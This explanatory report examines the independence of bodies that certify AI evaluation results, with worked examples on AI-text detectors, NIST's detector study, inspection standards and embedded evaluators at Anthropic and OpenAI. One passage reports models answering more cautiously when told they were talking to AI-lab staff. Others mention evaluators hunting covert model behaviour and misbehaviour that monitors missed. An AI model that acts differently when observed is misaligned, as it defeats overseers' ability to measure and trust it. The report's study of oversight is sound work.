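# Independence of bodies that certify AI evaluation results

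## What it means to certify an AI evaluation result

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system does, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly, how often it helps with a dangerous request, or how reliably it spots fraud. Developers, the organisations that build AI systems, quote the results when they release or sell a system, and customers, insurers and governments use them to make decisions. Few of these readers could repeat the test, because they cannot see inside the system, the test questions are secret, or the work costs too much. More openness would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details that matter for safety are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. Readers therefore rely on a certifier, a body that vouches for an evaluation result so that others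 can use it with confidence. Its certification is more credible when it has nothing to gain from the result.

### Four claims in one sentence

Take a certificate with a single line on it: "Detector D catches 93% of machine-written texts." A detector is a tool that classifies the inputs, outputs or behaviour of others, and D sorts essays into those that a person wrote and those that a language model wrote. Behind the line lies a simple procedure. Someone collected, say, 1,000 machine-written essays and ran D on them, and D flagged 930. Whoever certifies the line vouches for four separate claims:

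1. The system claim: the evaluator tested D, in the version that the reader will use.
2. The test claim: the evaluator used the stated texts under the stated rules.
3. The arithmetic claim: 93% is what D's outputs on those texts add up to.
4. The meaning claim: 93% describes what the reader takes it to describe.

Any of these can be false while the others are true.

The system claim fails if the developer hands over a version tuned for the evaluation, or updates D a week later and keeps the old certificate on its website. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose tying every finding to a named version, with its components, permitted uses and operating environment, and having the evaluator reassess after each update. (Recent US laws and bills use the term "independent verification organization",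 or IVO, for a licensed or designated outside body that assesses AI systems.) In their view, a finding should never apply to a whole model family or brand. Brundage and colleagues add that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want findings to state explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds.

In the test claim, "machine-written texts" could mean the unedited output of one old language model or essays from ten current models that students have since reworded. Whoever picks the 1,000 texts can change the score a lot without changing D. A developer who has seen the texts can also train D on them. Blind test data, which developers have not seen, guards against that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of independent evaluations on such data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST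 Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Even the arithmetic claim can be wrong. Suppose D crashes on 50 of the 1,000 essays and flags 884 of the remaining 950. D scores 93% if the crashes are left out and 88% if they count as misses. Only one of these figures follows from the rules the evaluator announced, and a reader who sees just the percentage cannot tell how the crashes were counted.

Readers go astray most easily on the meaning claim. A head teacher who sees "93%" may conclude that an essay flagged by D is almost certainly machine-written. Suppose that 100 of the school's 1,000 essays are machine-written, and that D also wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. D then flags 93 machine-written essays and 45 honest ones, so a third of the accused students did their own work. The certificate was true throughout; it simply had nothing on it about false alarms. (A tool that flags every text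 catches 100%.)

AI systems can also behave differently when they are being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks fixed and varied who the models were told they were talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when told they were talking to employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a test score may not exactly reflect how a model behaves with ordinary users.

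The standards used by testing and certification bodies across industries have separate words for these two kinds of checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines verification as confirming that a claim is true, such as one about results already obtained, and validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use. The system, test and arithmetic claims need verification, and the meaning claim needs validation. A certifier who has done only the verification should state that on the certificate.

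### Who does what

Five roles recur in this work. The developer builds the AI system. The evaluator tests it and produces the result. The certifier vouches for the result, and may be the same body as the evaluator. The accreditor judges whether the certifier is competent and impartial. The reader is anyone who relies on the certificate, such as a school, an insurer or a regulator.

ISO and IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. A first-party assessor provides the thing being assessed. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it, as a school does when it tries out a product before buying. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

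Under these definitions, investors count as first parties, and so does an outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control. An external evaluator is therefore not necessarily a third party. The examples of second parties include regulators and consumer groups, because they represent users. A regulator's own test of D would be second-party work, even if the regulator had no sympathy for the developer.

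People also use "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" loosely, often as grander words for a test. They are different activities with different products.

Testing, the standard's term for measurement, determines a characteristic by a set procedure. It produces a number, which does not by itself show whether a requirement has been met.

An audit compares evidence with requirements set in advance. An auditor might check whether the evaluator kept the test essays away from D's developer, or whether a company's safety controls work as described. In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously check whether what the most advanced developers say about safety and security is true. The outsiders also judge how well each company's systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Brundage and colleagues grade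 audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets stated requirements; IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the objects as products, processes, systems or persons. When a developer makes the same statement about its own product, the proper word is "declaration", as the extract from the standard in Gaia-X's *Attestation* makes clear. The same extract carries a warning that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. (The standard's general term for issuing any of these statements is "attestation". Computer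 engineers use that word for something else, a signed report from a sealed area of a processor.)

A certifier needs a requirement to check against, and a score of 93% is not one. The certifier can supply a requirement in two ways. It can certify that D catches at least 90% of the texts in a named test, or that the developer's figure of 93% is true as stated. The standard allows both, since a claim can be assessed just as a product can. Certifying the figure does not mean approving the detector, because a valid certificate could confirm that D catches only 12% of the texts.

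In accreditation, an accreditor assesses the certifier. Accreditation is only as credible as the accreditor, whose authority, ISO/IEC note, may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. A reader who sees "accredited" on a certificate should ask who accredited the certifier and for what kind of work.

### What independence covers

ISO/IEC defines independence narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another organisation, and treats freedom from bias and conflicts of interest separately, as impartiality. Writers on AI evaluation usually want both when they ask for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. Its conditions for independence cover business ties and payment as well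 as ownership and control. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

In this wider sense, independence is freedom from any interest or control, by the developer or its rivals, that could shape the method, the finding or its publication. It divides into six parts:

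- Ownership: neither the developer nor a rival owns or governs the certifier, and the certifier holds no shares in either.
- Money: the certifier's pay does not depend on the finding, and it has no other significant business with the developer.
- Staff: people do not move straight from the developer to the certifier or back; Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions.
- Method: the certifier chooses the test and the metrics, and does more than confirm the ones that the developer selected.
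- Infrastructure: the test runs, and the logs stay, on machines where the developer cannot alter them.
- Publication: the certifier decides what to publish, bad results included, and the developer can redact only for narrow reasons such as security or privacy.

A certifier can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. A charity that owns no shares and takes no fees may still need the developer's permission for all its access to the model. Kalkar and colleagues say the most advanced developers largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Most of that control has nothing to do with ownership, so a certifier's statement that it "has no financial interest" in the developer gives readers only a small part of what they need to know.

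### What a signature adds

A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that lets anyone check who signed a record and whether it has changed since. It does not show that the record is trustworthy in general, though people often present it that way. If D's developer tests D on easy texts, writes "93%" and signs the file, the signature is valid but the number is no less biased. If an impartial laboratory instead measures 83% and emails the developer an unsigned report, the developer can change the 8 to a 9 before posting it, and readers get a false number even though the laboratory was independent.

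| Claim | What a signature supports | What independence supports |
|---|---|---|
| System | The signer named this version, and nobody has swapped the name since | The signer had no stake in testing a flattering version or naming the wrong one |
| Test | The signer named this test, and nobody has swapped it since | The signer had no stake in choosing an easy test |
| Arithmetic | This is the number that the signer wrote, right or wrong | The signer had no stake in dropping bad runs; honest mistakes remain |
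| Meaning | Nothing | The signer was free to state limits that the developer would rather leave out |

A signature supports the system and test claims only by identifying which version and which test the signer vouched for. It also protects the number from later changes, but doesn't make it correct. Independence supports the good faith behind all four claims. It matters most for the meaning claim, because choosing a fair test and describing its limits require judgement, which a reader cannot check the way they would check a sum.

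A second person can check the arithmetic claim by recalculating the number from the saved outputs and the scoring rules. Unlike the other claims, it can't be established by a signature or by independence. Independence doesn't establish competence either, because an evaluator with no ties to anyone can still build a bad test. Expert review or accreditation is needed to check the evaluator's competence.

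### The White House accord and its missing definitions

Outside assessment had broad support in principle before the autumn of 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of leading developers, wrote that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add "methodological independence", though only "where appropriate". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

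On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to set up: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

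After a meeting on 3 December, the White House added dates to the pledges. It announced that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

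The main criticism of the accord, made by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that it does not say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Another working auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also asks for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

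Both critics work in the audit business, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so they may well gain from strict rules about who can do the work, but the gap is real. Two weeks before the signing, Krywko had reported that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit, so each signatory can for now supply its own definition. Anthropic has published one that includes its bar on equity and dependence, but the accord does not oblige the other five to adopt it. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves open what the outsider will produce. One signatory could commission an audit of its controls and another a set of test scores, and both could report that they had kept their word.

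## Why a certifier should not build what it measures

Any definition of an independent auditor should begin by ruling out whoever built the system. That rule would make sense even if no builder ever lied, because an honest measurement leaves the measurer a lot of choice. To test Detector D, for example, someone has to decide:

- which texts to use, in which languages and on which subjects
- which language models produce the machine-written ones, and from what prompts
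- how sure D must be before a text counts as flagged
- which texts to leave out, such as very short ones or ones on which D crashes
- when to stop testing.

Each question has several defensible answers, which lead to different scores. D's developer gains from the answers that raise the score, and can end up choosing them without planning to. Suppose a first test on 1,000 essays gives a disappointing 88%. The engineers look for a cause, find 30 badly formatted essays that D missed, remove them and get 91%. If the first test had given 95%, they would have had no reason to look, and the badly formatted essays would have stayed in.

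A builder testing its own product can reasonably leave out badly formatted essays, but not if it decides to do so only after seeing a poor score. The published rules look the same in both cases. Because readers cannot tell which choices a builder made to raise its score, they have to discount every builder's results, including those of scrupulous builders. An outside measurer faces the same choices and may make them badly, but it has no product whose score it wants to raise.

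### The best of ten fair tests

A simple calculation shows how much a builder can gain without making a false statement. Suppose that D catches 90% of machine-written essays overall, and that its developer tests it on 225 of them, drawn at random. Chance alone gives the scores on such tests a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of tests will score between 88% and 92%.

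Now the developer draws ten separate sets of 225 essays and reports only the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score is therefore 90 + 1.54 × 2, or about 93%. The developer can publish "Detector D catches 93% of machine-written texts" based on a fair sample and correct arithmetic. Two sets would have added 1.1 points, and a hundred would have added 5.

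The effect on a comparison is larger. Suppose that a rival detector, E, is exactly as good as D, and that its developer tests it once and reports the result. There are now eleven draws from the same distribution, and E's is the highest only one time in eleven. D looks better the other ten times. (The same arithmetic favours a developer that privately tries many versions on a public leaderboard and publishes the best.)

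The gain from picking the best of the ten sets shrinks if they share many of the same essays, since their scores then rise and fall together. It also shrinks as the sets get larger. With 22,500 essays in each set, picking the best adds only 0.3 points. But larger sets don't reduce the effect of choices that change the average score, such as the choice of genre, and that effect can be far larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, had language models imitate the style of particular writers and ran commercial detectors on the results. One detector, Pangram, missed 1% of the imitated fiction and 25% of the imitated scientific writing, so a developer who can choose the genre can raise the score without relying much on luck.

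### Two products, two thresholds

Most detectors give each text a score, and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Suppose that D and E perform like this:

| False alarms allowed | D catches | E catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of human texts | 85% | 75% |
| 5% of human texts | 93% | 97% |

D's developer will publish the first row and point out that a university must not accuse honest students. E's developer will publish the second row, because a website that filters spam can tolerate checking a few extra texts. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither row alone justifies calling one product better.

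Real detectors differ in the same way. The Decoder describes a University of Chicago study in which only Pangram kept its high accuracy when the false alarm rate was capped at 0.5%. Pangram therefore has reason to favour a strict cap, and its rivals a looser one. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the detector Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human text, so its rank depends on how the measurer weighs missed AI text against false alarms.

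Whoever measures a detector must also decide how to score verdicts that fall between "human" and "AI". Pangram and GPTZero, a competing detector, sometimes label a text "mixed". Epoch AI counted that label as a miss, because its AI passages contained no human writing. Counting it as a catch would have cut Pangram's miss rate on imitated text from 10.1% to 6.1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that treating "mixed" as AI and also accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false-alarm rate about tenfold on essays from before ChatGPT. A detector's builder would be tempted to count "mixed" as correct on both AI and human texts. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, ruled this out for human texts by counting a false alarm whenever a tool failed to label a human abstract as human.

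### NIST's test of other people's detectors

In 2024 NIST, which has no detector to sell, tested AI text generators and detectors entered by outside teams. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Generator teams used AI to summarise about 25 news articles in at most 250 words, and tried to pass the summaries off as human work. Detector teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely AI". NIST kept the answers to itself. Some teams entered both a generator and a detector, and NIST's comparisons left out any scores a team's detector gave its own generator.

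Of the 172 entities that registered, 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. The detectors faced three rounds:

| Round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside detector teams | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161, including one from NIST |

NIST relied mainly on two measures. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUC covers every possible threshold, so a team cannot improve it by moving the threshold.

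AUC is limited, though, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every human summary 0.90 and every AI summary 0.95 has a perfect AUC, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it labels every human summary as AI-written. The second measure, the Brier score, reflects this error. It is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the truth, where AI counts as 1 and human as 0, so lower is better. In this example, the AI summaries get (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, and the human ones get 0.90², or 0.81. NIST reported the two groups separately. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25, and NIST treated anything above that on human texts as poor calibration.

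*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) gives an example of this problem in detectors for Kazakh texts. The researchers trained two detectors for Kazakh that ranked texts well, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 they flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages as AI-written. One public detector trained on English flagged 81.4%.

In NIST's first round, AUC ranged from 0.34 to 1. On summaries by the language model GPT-3.5, 12 of the 50 entries had an AUC above 0.9 and good Brier scores on both kinds of text. One team submitted eight entries, one of which reached an AUC of 0.996 on these summaries and another 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. The weaker entry gave every summary a score at or near zero, so its Brier score on the AI texts was 1, the worst possible. The team did nothing wrong, since trying out different versions is normal development work. NIST published both results, but if the team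 had tested itself, it could have published only the 0.996.

Later rounds had more entries with an AUC near 1, and Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors improved. This evidence is fairly weak, because the texts changed between rounds and five of the eleven teams had left by the third. Teams also saw their results after each entry, and one team made 92 entries in the last round. With that much feedback, a team can fit its detector to the test without seeing the answers, even if the measurer is independent.

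Some detectors still failed badly against particular generators. The lowest AUC in the third round was 0.008, which means the detector rated almost every AI summary as more human than the human ones. Buyers cannot use these results to choose a product, because NIST identified the teams only by codes. The study also covered only news summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, while most disputes in schools are about work that mixes the two.

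### Vendors' claims and outside tests

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a paper for an Association for Computing Machinery conference, compares vendors' advertised figures with the researchers' own test. Pangram advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI text and almost no false alarms. GPTZero advertised that it caught 99.60% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.08% of human text. The researchers had the language model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts from four academic fields in several ways, then ran both detectors on the originals and the rewrites at a threshold of 0.5.

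| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts from 2013–15: wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article: missed | about 3% | about 15% |
| Human abstracts that AI had reworded: flagged | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| All AI versions after a "humaniser", a tool for evading detectors: missed | 97–99% | 96% |

This test does not contradict the false-alarm claims. Epoch AI also found no false alarms for either product in 495 human passages. But a test of this size cannot confirm a rate as low as 0.08%, because finding no errors in 306 abstracts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

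One outside tester measured GPTZero's miss rate at 15%, much worse than advertised. Another, Epoch AI, gave language models a simple prompt and found that GPTZero missed only 2 of 297 passages, or about 1%. Neither tester had a detector to sell, and their results probably differ because they used different kinds of text and different versions of GPTZero. Separating the measurer from the builder removes a motive for choosing a flattering test, but the result still depends on which test is chosen.

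Whether the third row shows success or failure depends on the rule being applied. A school that bans all AI help would count these flags as catches, while one that allows polishing would count them as false accusations. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their prompt asked for more than corrected grammar. They are less careful when they compare flag rates of 9–15% on abstracts from 2023–25 with the vendors' claims of under 1%, because some of the people who wrote those abstracts may well have used AI. They also thank Pangram for the use of its software interface. The tie is small and disclosed, but readers should know of it because Pangram did better on wholly AI-written text.

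Much of the gap comes from the kinds of text the vendors tested, and on this evidence their figures are not lies. But a head teacher who reads "99.98%" is unlikely to guess that a humaniser defeats the product almost every time. Builders do sometimes publish bad news about their own products. The review *Reimagining pharmacology education* (2026) reports that Turnitin launched a detector with a claimed false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 and admitted, once customers were using it, that the rate could be up to four times higher. OpenAI withdrew its own detector within six months because it recognised only 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

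### How a standard for inspectors grades separation

Other industries have had to decide how far an inspector must stand from a product's maker. The international standard ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for inspection bodies, which examine things like lifts, vehicles and factories. Its 2012 edition sorted them into three types:

- Type A was independent of everyone involved, and had no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining what it inspected.
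- Type B was a separate unit inside an organisation that did some of those things, and it inspected only for that organisation.
- Type C could belong to a manufacturer and inspect for outside customers too, provided that different people made and inspected any given item.

Many guides still list these types, but the third edition of the standard, published in March 2026, replaces them with two, Type A and Type non-A (ISO, 2026). According to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditor of laboratories and inspectors, Type A now explicitly excludes bodies that make, supply or use "similar competitive items", as well as those linked to such businesses through ownership, board members or contracts that could influence an inspection. The rules for Type non-A follow those for the old Type C, requiring separate responsibilities and, with some exceptions, different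 people. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from the vehicle inspectors' association CITA, notes that both types must still be impartial.

Both sets of labels will be in use for a while, because *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditor UKAS, gives inspection bodies three years to change over. An inspection body can also be Type A for one activity and non-A for another, so the type on its letterhead may not apply to a particular certificate.

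The standard has no special rules for AI evaluation, but its grades apply well to it. D's developer could not inspect D as a Type A body, though it might qualify as another type. The maker of E could not be Type A either, and an evaluator that sells monitoring tools for AI agents could not be Type A for any product of that kind. The ban on use is harder to apply because most evaluators of language models use a language model to write code or grade answers. Read literally, the ban would leave hardly any of them eligible for Type A. A certification scheme for AI would have to exempt ordinary use as a customer and require the certifier to disclose it.

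### What builders know

The best argument for letting builders measure their own systems is their competence. They know where a system tends to fail, they can inspect parts of it that outsiders never see, and they can test a new version the day it exists. The Frontier Model Forum makes this case on behalf of the leading developers. Its members describe outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it, and note that few outside bodies can yet do it rigorously. These companies would rather keep control of testing, but the shortage of outside expertise is real.

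The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has also accepted part of the argument. Its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) judged internal evaluations to be "more mature and robust currently" than independent ones, but NTIA concluded that self-assessments are "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because companies may be more forgiving of themselves. NTIA also quoted a comment from the law firm DLA Piper, which recommended building AI assessments into companies' existing accountability structures where possible. Because of this quotation, people sometimes wrongly credit NTIA with the view that internal assessment should be the default.

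NTIA adds that companies may search less hard for faults if they must publish everything they find. If so, developers need room to test in private, and a certifier that demanded publication of every internal result could leave everyone knowing less. This is a reason to do internal tests, but not to accept them as certificates. Internal tests can help an engineer find and repair D's worst failures, but a school deciding whether to buy D needs a number that nobody has hand-picked.

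### Letting the builder supply the test

One compromise is for the developer to contribute its knowledge, and even its tests, while another body makes the certification decision and signs it. The Frontier Model Forum describes one version of this, called "confirmation", in which outsiders repeat the developer's tests or review their design. According to the Forum, repeating a test often reveals errors in the original set-up or shows that small changes in the prompts alter the result.

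How far a certifier can correct the best-of-ten problem depends on what it does. Suppose D's developer hands over the 225 essays on which D scored 93%. If the certifier runs D on the same essays, it will get 93% again and certify the extra 3 points. If it collects 225 new essays by the same recipe, it can expect about 90%, because the developer's luck doesn't carry over. But the developer may also have chosen a recipe that raises D's score, for instance unedited essays from one old language model. New essays from that recipe will give D the same advantage, so the certifier has to change the recipe to remove it.

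The compromise therefore works if the certifier can reject the developer's tests, add its own, and settle the texts, threshold, exclusions and stopping point before it sees any of D's results. If D passes a test its developer supplied, the certifier also needs an outside test, because the developer has an interest in choosing tests that D will pass. The certifier has little reason to suspect the developer's choice of a test that D fails.

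*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers four possible developers of these outside tests: governments, governments working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and AI companies themselves. It proposes nine criteria for finding developers who are both capable and suitable, treating competence and conflicts of interest as separate questions. The paper also warns that developing an evaluation can be hard to separate from conducting it. A company that supplied only the test may have written the prompts, the scoring rules and the instructions for running it, leaving the certifier few choices to make.

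The certifier therefore needs people who know enough about detectors to recognise a test designed to make one look better than it is, and such people are hard to find outside the companies that build detectors. Without them, the certifier can check the developer's arithmetic but can't judge whether its choice of essays skewed the result.

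## Checking the certifier's ownership, staff and access

People who can tell when a test makes an AI system look too good have often learned to do so at the companies that build these systems, or alongside people who work there. They may have former colleagues at a developer, own shares in it or hope to work for it. Anyone setting up or choosing a certifier has to decide which of these ties disqualify an evaluator and which the evaluator only has to declare.

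In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard for this called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their reports. Early adopters include Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models.

### Which ties bar an evaluator

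Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. An evaluation that fails this condition cannot meet the standard, even if the evaluator discloses that control. Most other ties fall under a separate condition, which requires the evaluator to clearly disclose its potential conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the standard, quotes both conditions.

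The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter on evaluators who work inside developers adds more restrictions. The letter is not binding, but a buyer can write its terms into a contract.

| Tie | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns, governs or financially controls the evaluator | Bar | AEF-1 and the letter |
| The evaluator does other significant business with the developer | Bar | The letter |
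| A payment or other reward depends on the finding | Bar | The letter |
| The developer has editorial control over the report | Bar, though it may redact for narrow reasons | The letter |
| Someone on the evaluation also works for the developer | Disclosure | AEF-1 |
| Someone on the evaluation owns shares in the developer | Disclosure | AEF-1 |

The last two rows look too lenient. Suppose someone testing Detector D owns $200,000 of shares in its developer, and a good result would raise the share price by 5%. The tester would gain $10,000 from a good result. This reward depends on the finding, and the letter would bar it if it were paid as a fee. Anthropic's rule that its evaluators hold no equity is the better one for a certifier to copy. An employee of D's developer also shouldn't test D for a certificate, even with full disclosure.

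If shares bring in $10,000, a tester's household gains the same amount whether the tester or their spouse owns them, so a question about shareholdings has to cover family too. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is lenient about relatives and friends. In his example, a man leaves a company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist would reveal the gift.

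Neither document prohibits a fixed fee, but evaluators disagree about whether to take one. METR relies on donations, though it accepts free access and tokens (the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models) from developers. Transluce allows itself to charge developers if both sides disclose the payment, but according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it had not done a paid evaluation when it last updated the policy. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for models working covertly against their developers, argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in established industries.

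Editorial control is easy to overlook because it leaves no mark on the finished report. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about the results. METR disclosed this in a note at the top. The note isn't evidence that OpenAI changed anything, but readers can't know what METR would have written without needing approval, so the report fails the letter's test of full editorial control.

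AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. A buyer can read the policy before hiring the evaluator and compare it with the disclosures in past reports.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator needs the developer's cooperation every day, so checking its ownership and income is not enough to establish its independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. He compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

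The Forum followed with its letter on 18 September. It called for access equal to that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, private conversations with relevant staff, and direct contact with the developer's board. It also asked for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Three of the five arrangements look like this:

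| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, company equipment, workspace | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and their transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
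| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's access terms at Anthropic come closest to those in the letter. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR employees have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports on the equipment, the workspace and the power to require redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports the lack of a veto.

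OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening has a legitimate purpose, since attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But OpenAI could also use screening to keep out a harsh critic, so an evaluator should report any rejections and the reasons for them.

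Conversations with employees are the most awkward part of the Apollo agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as limited in scope and says Apollo may explain those limits publicly. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report any refusal to confirm.

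In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She said access to employees matters because they tell an evaluator what it is missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

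METR's planned work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), especially failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a further test of the monitors.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, differs from the others because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he is right, going by the published description. The work may be valuable, but a certifier would need to check it separately before basing a certificate on it. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying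 Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An offer to buy a company can sway everyone in it, just as a job offer can sway one person, so a conflict check should cover both.

### Delay and departure

A developer with no veto can still delay a report. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to request a delay before publication. Two months earlier, the company had listed time to fix findings among its principles for outside assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

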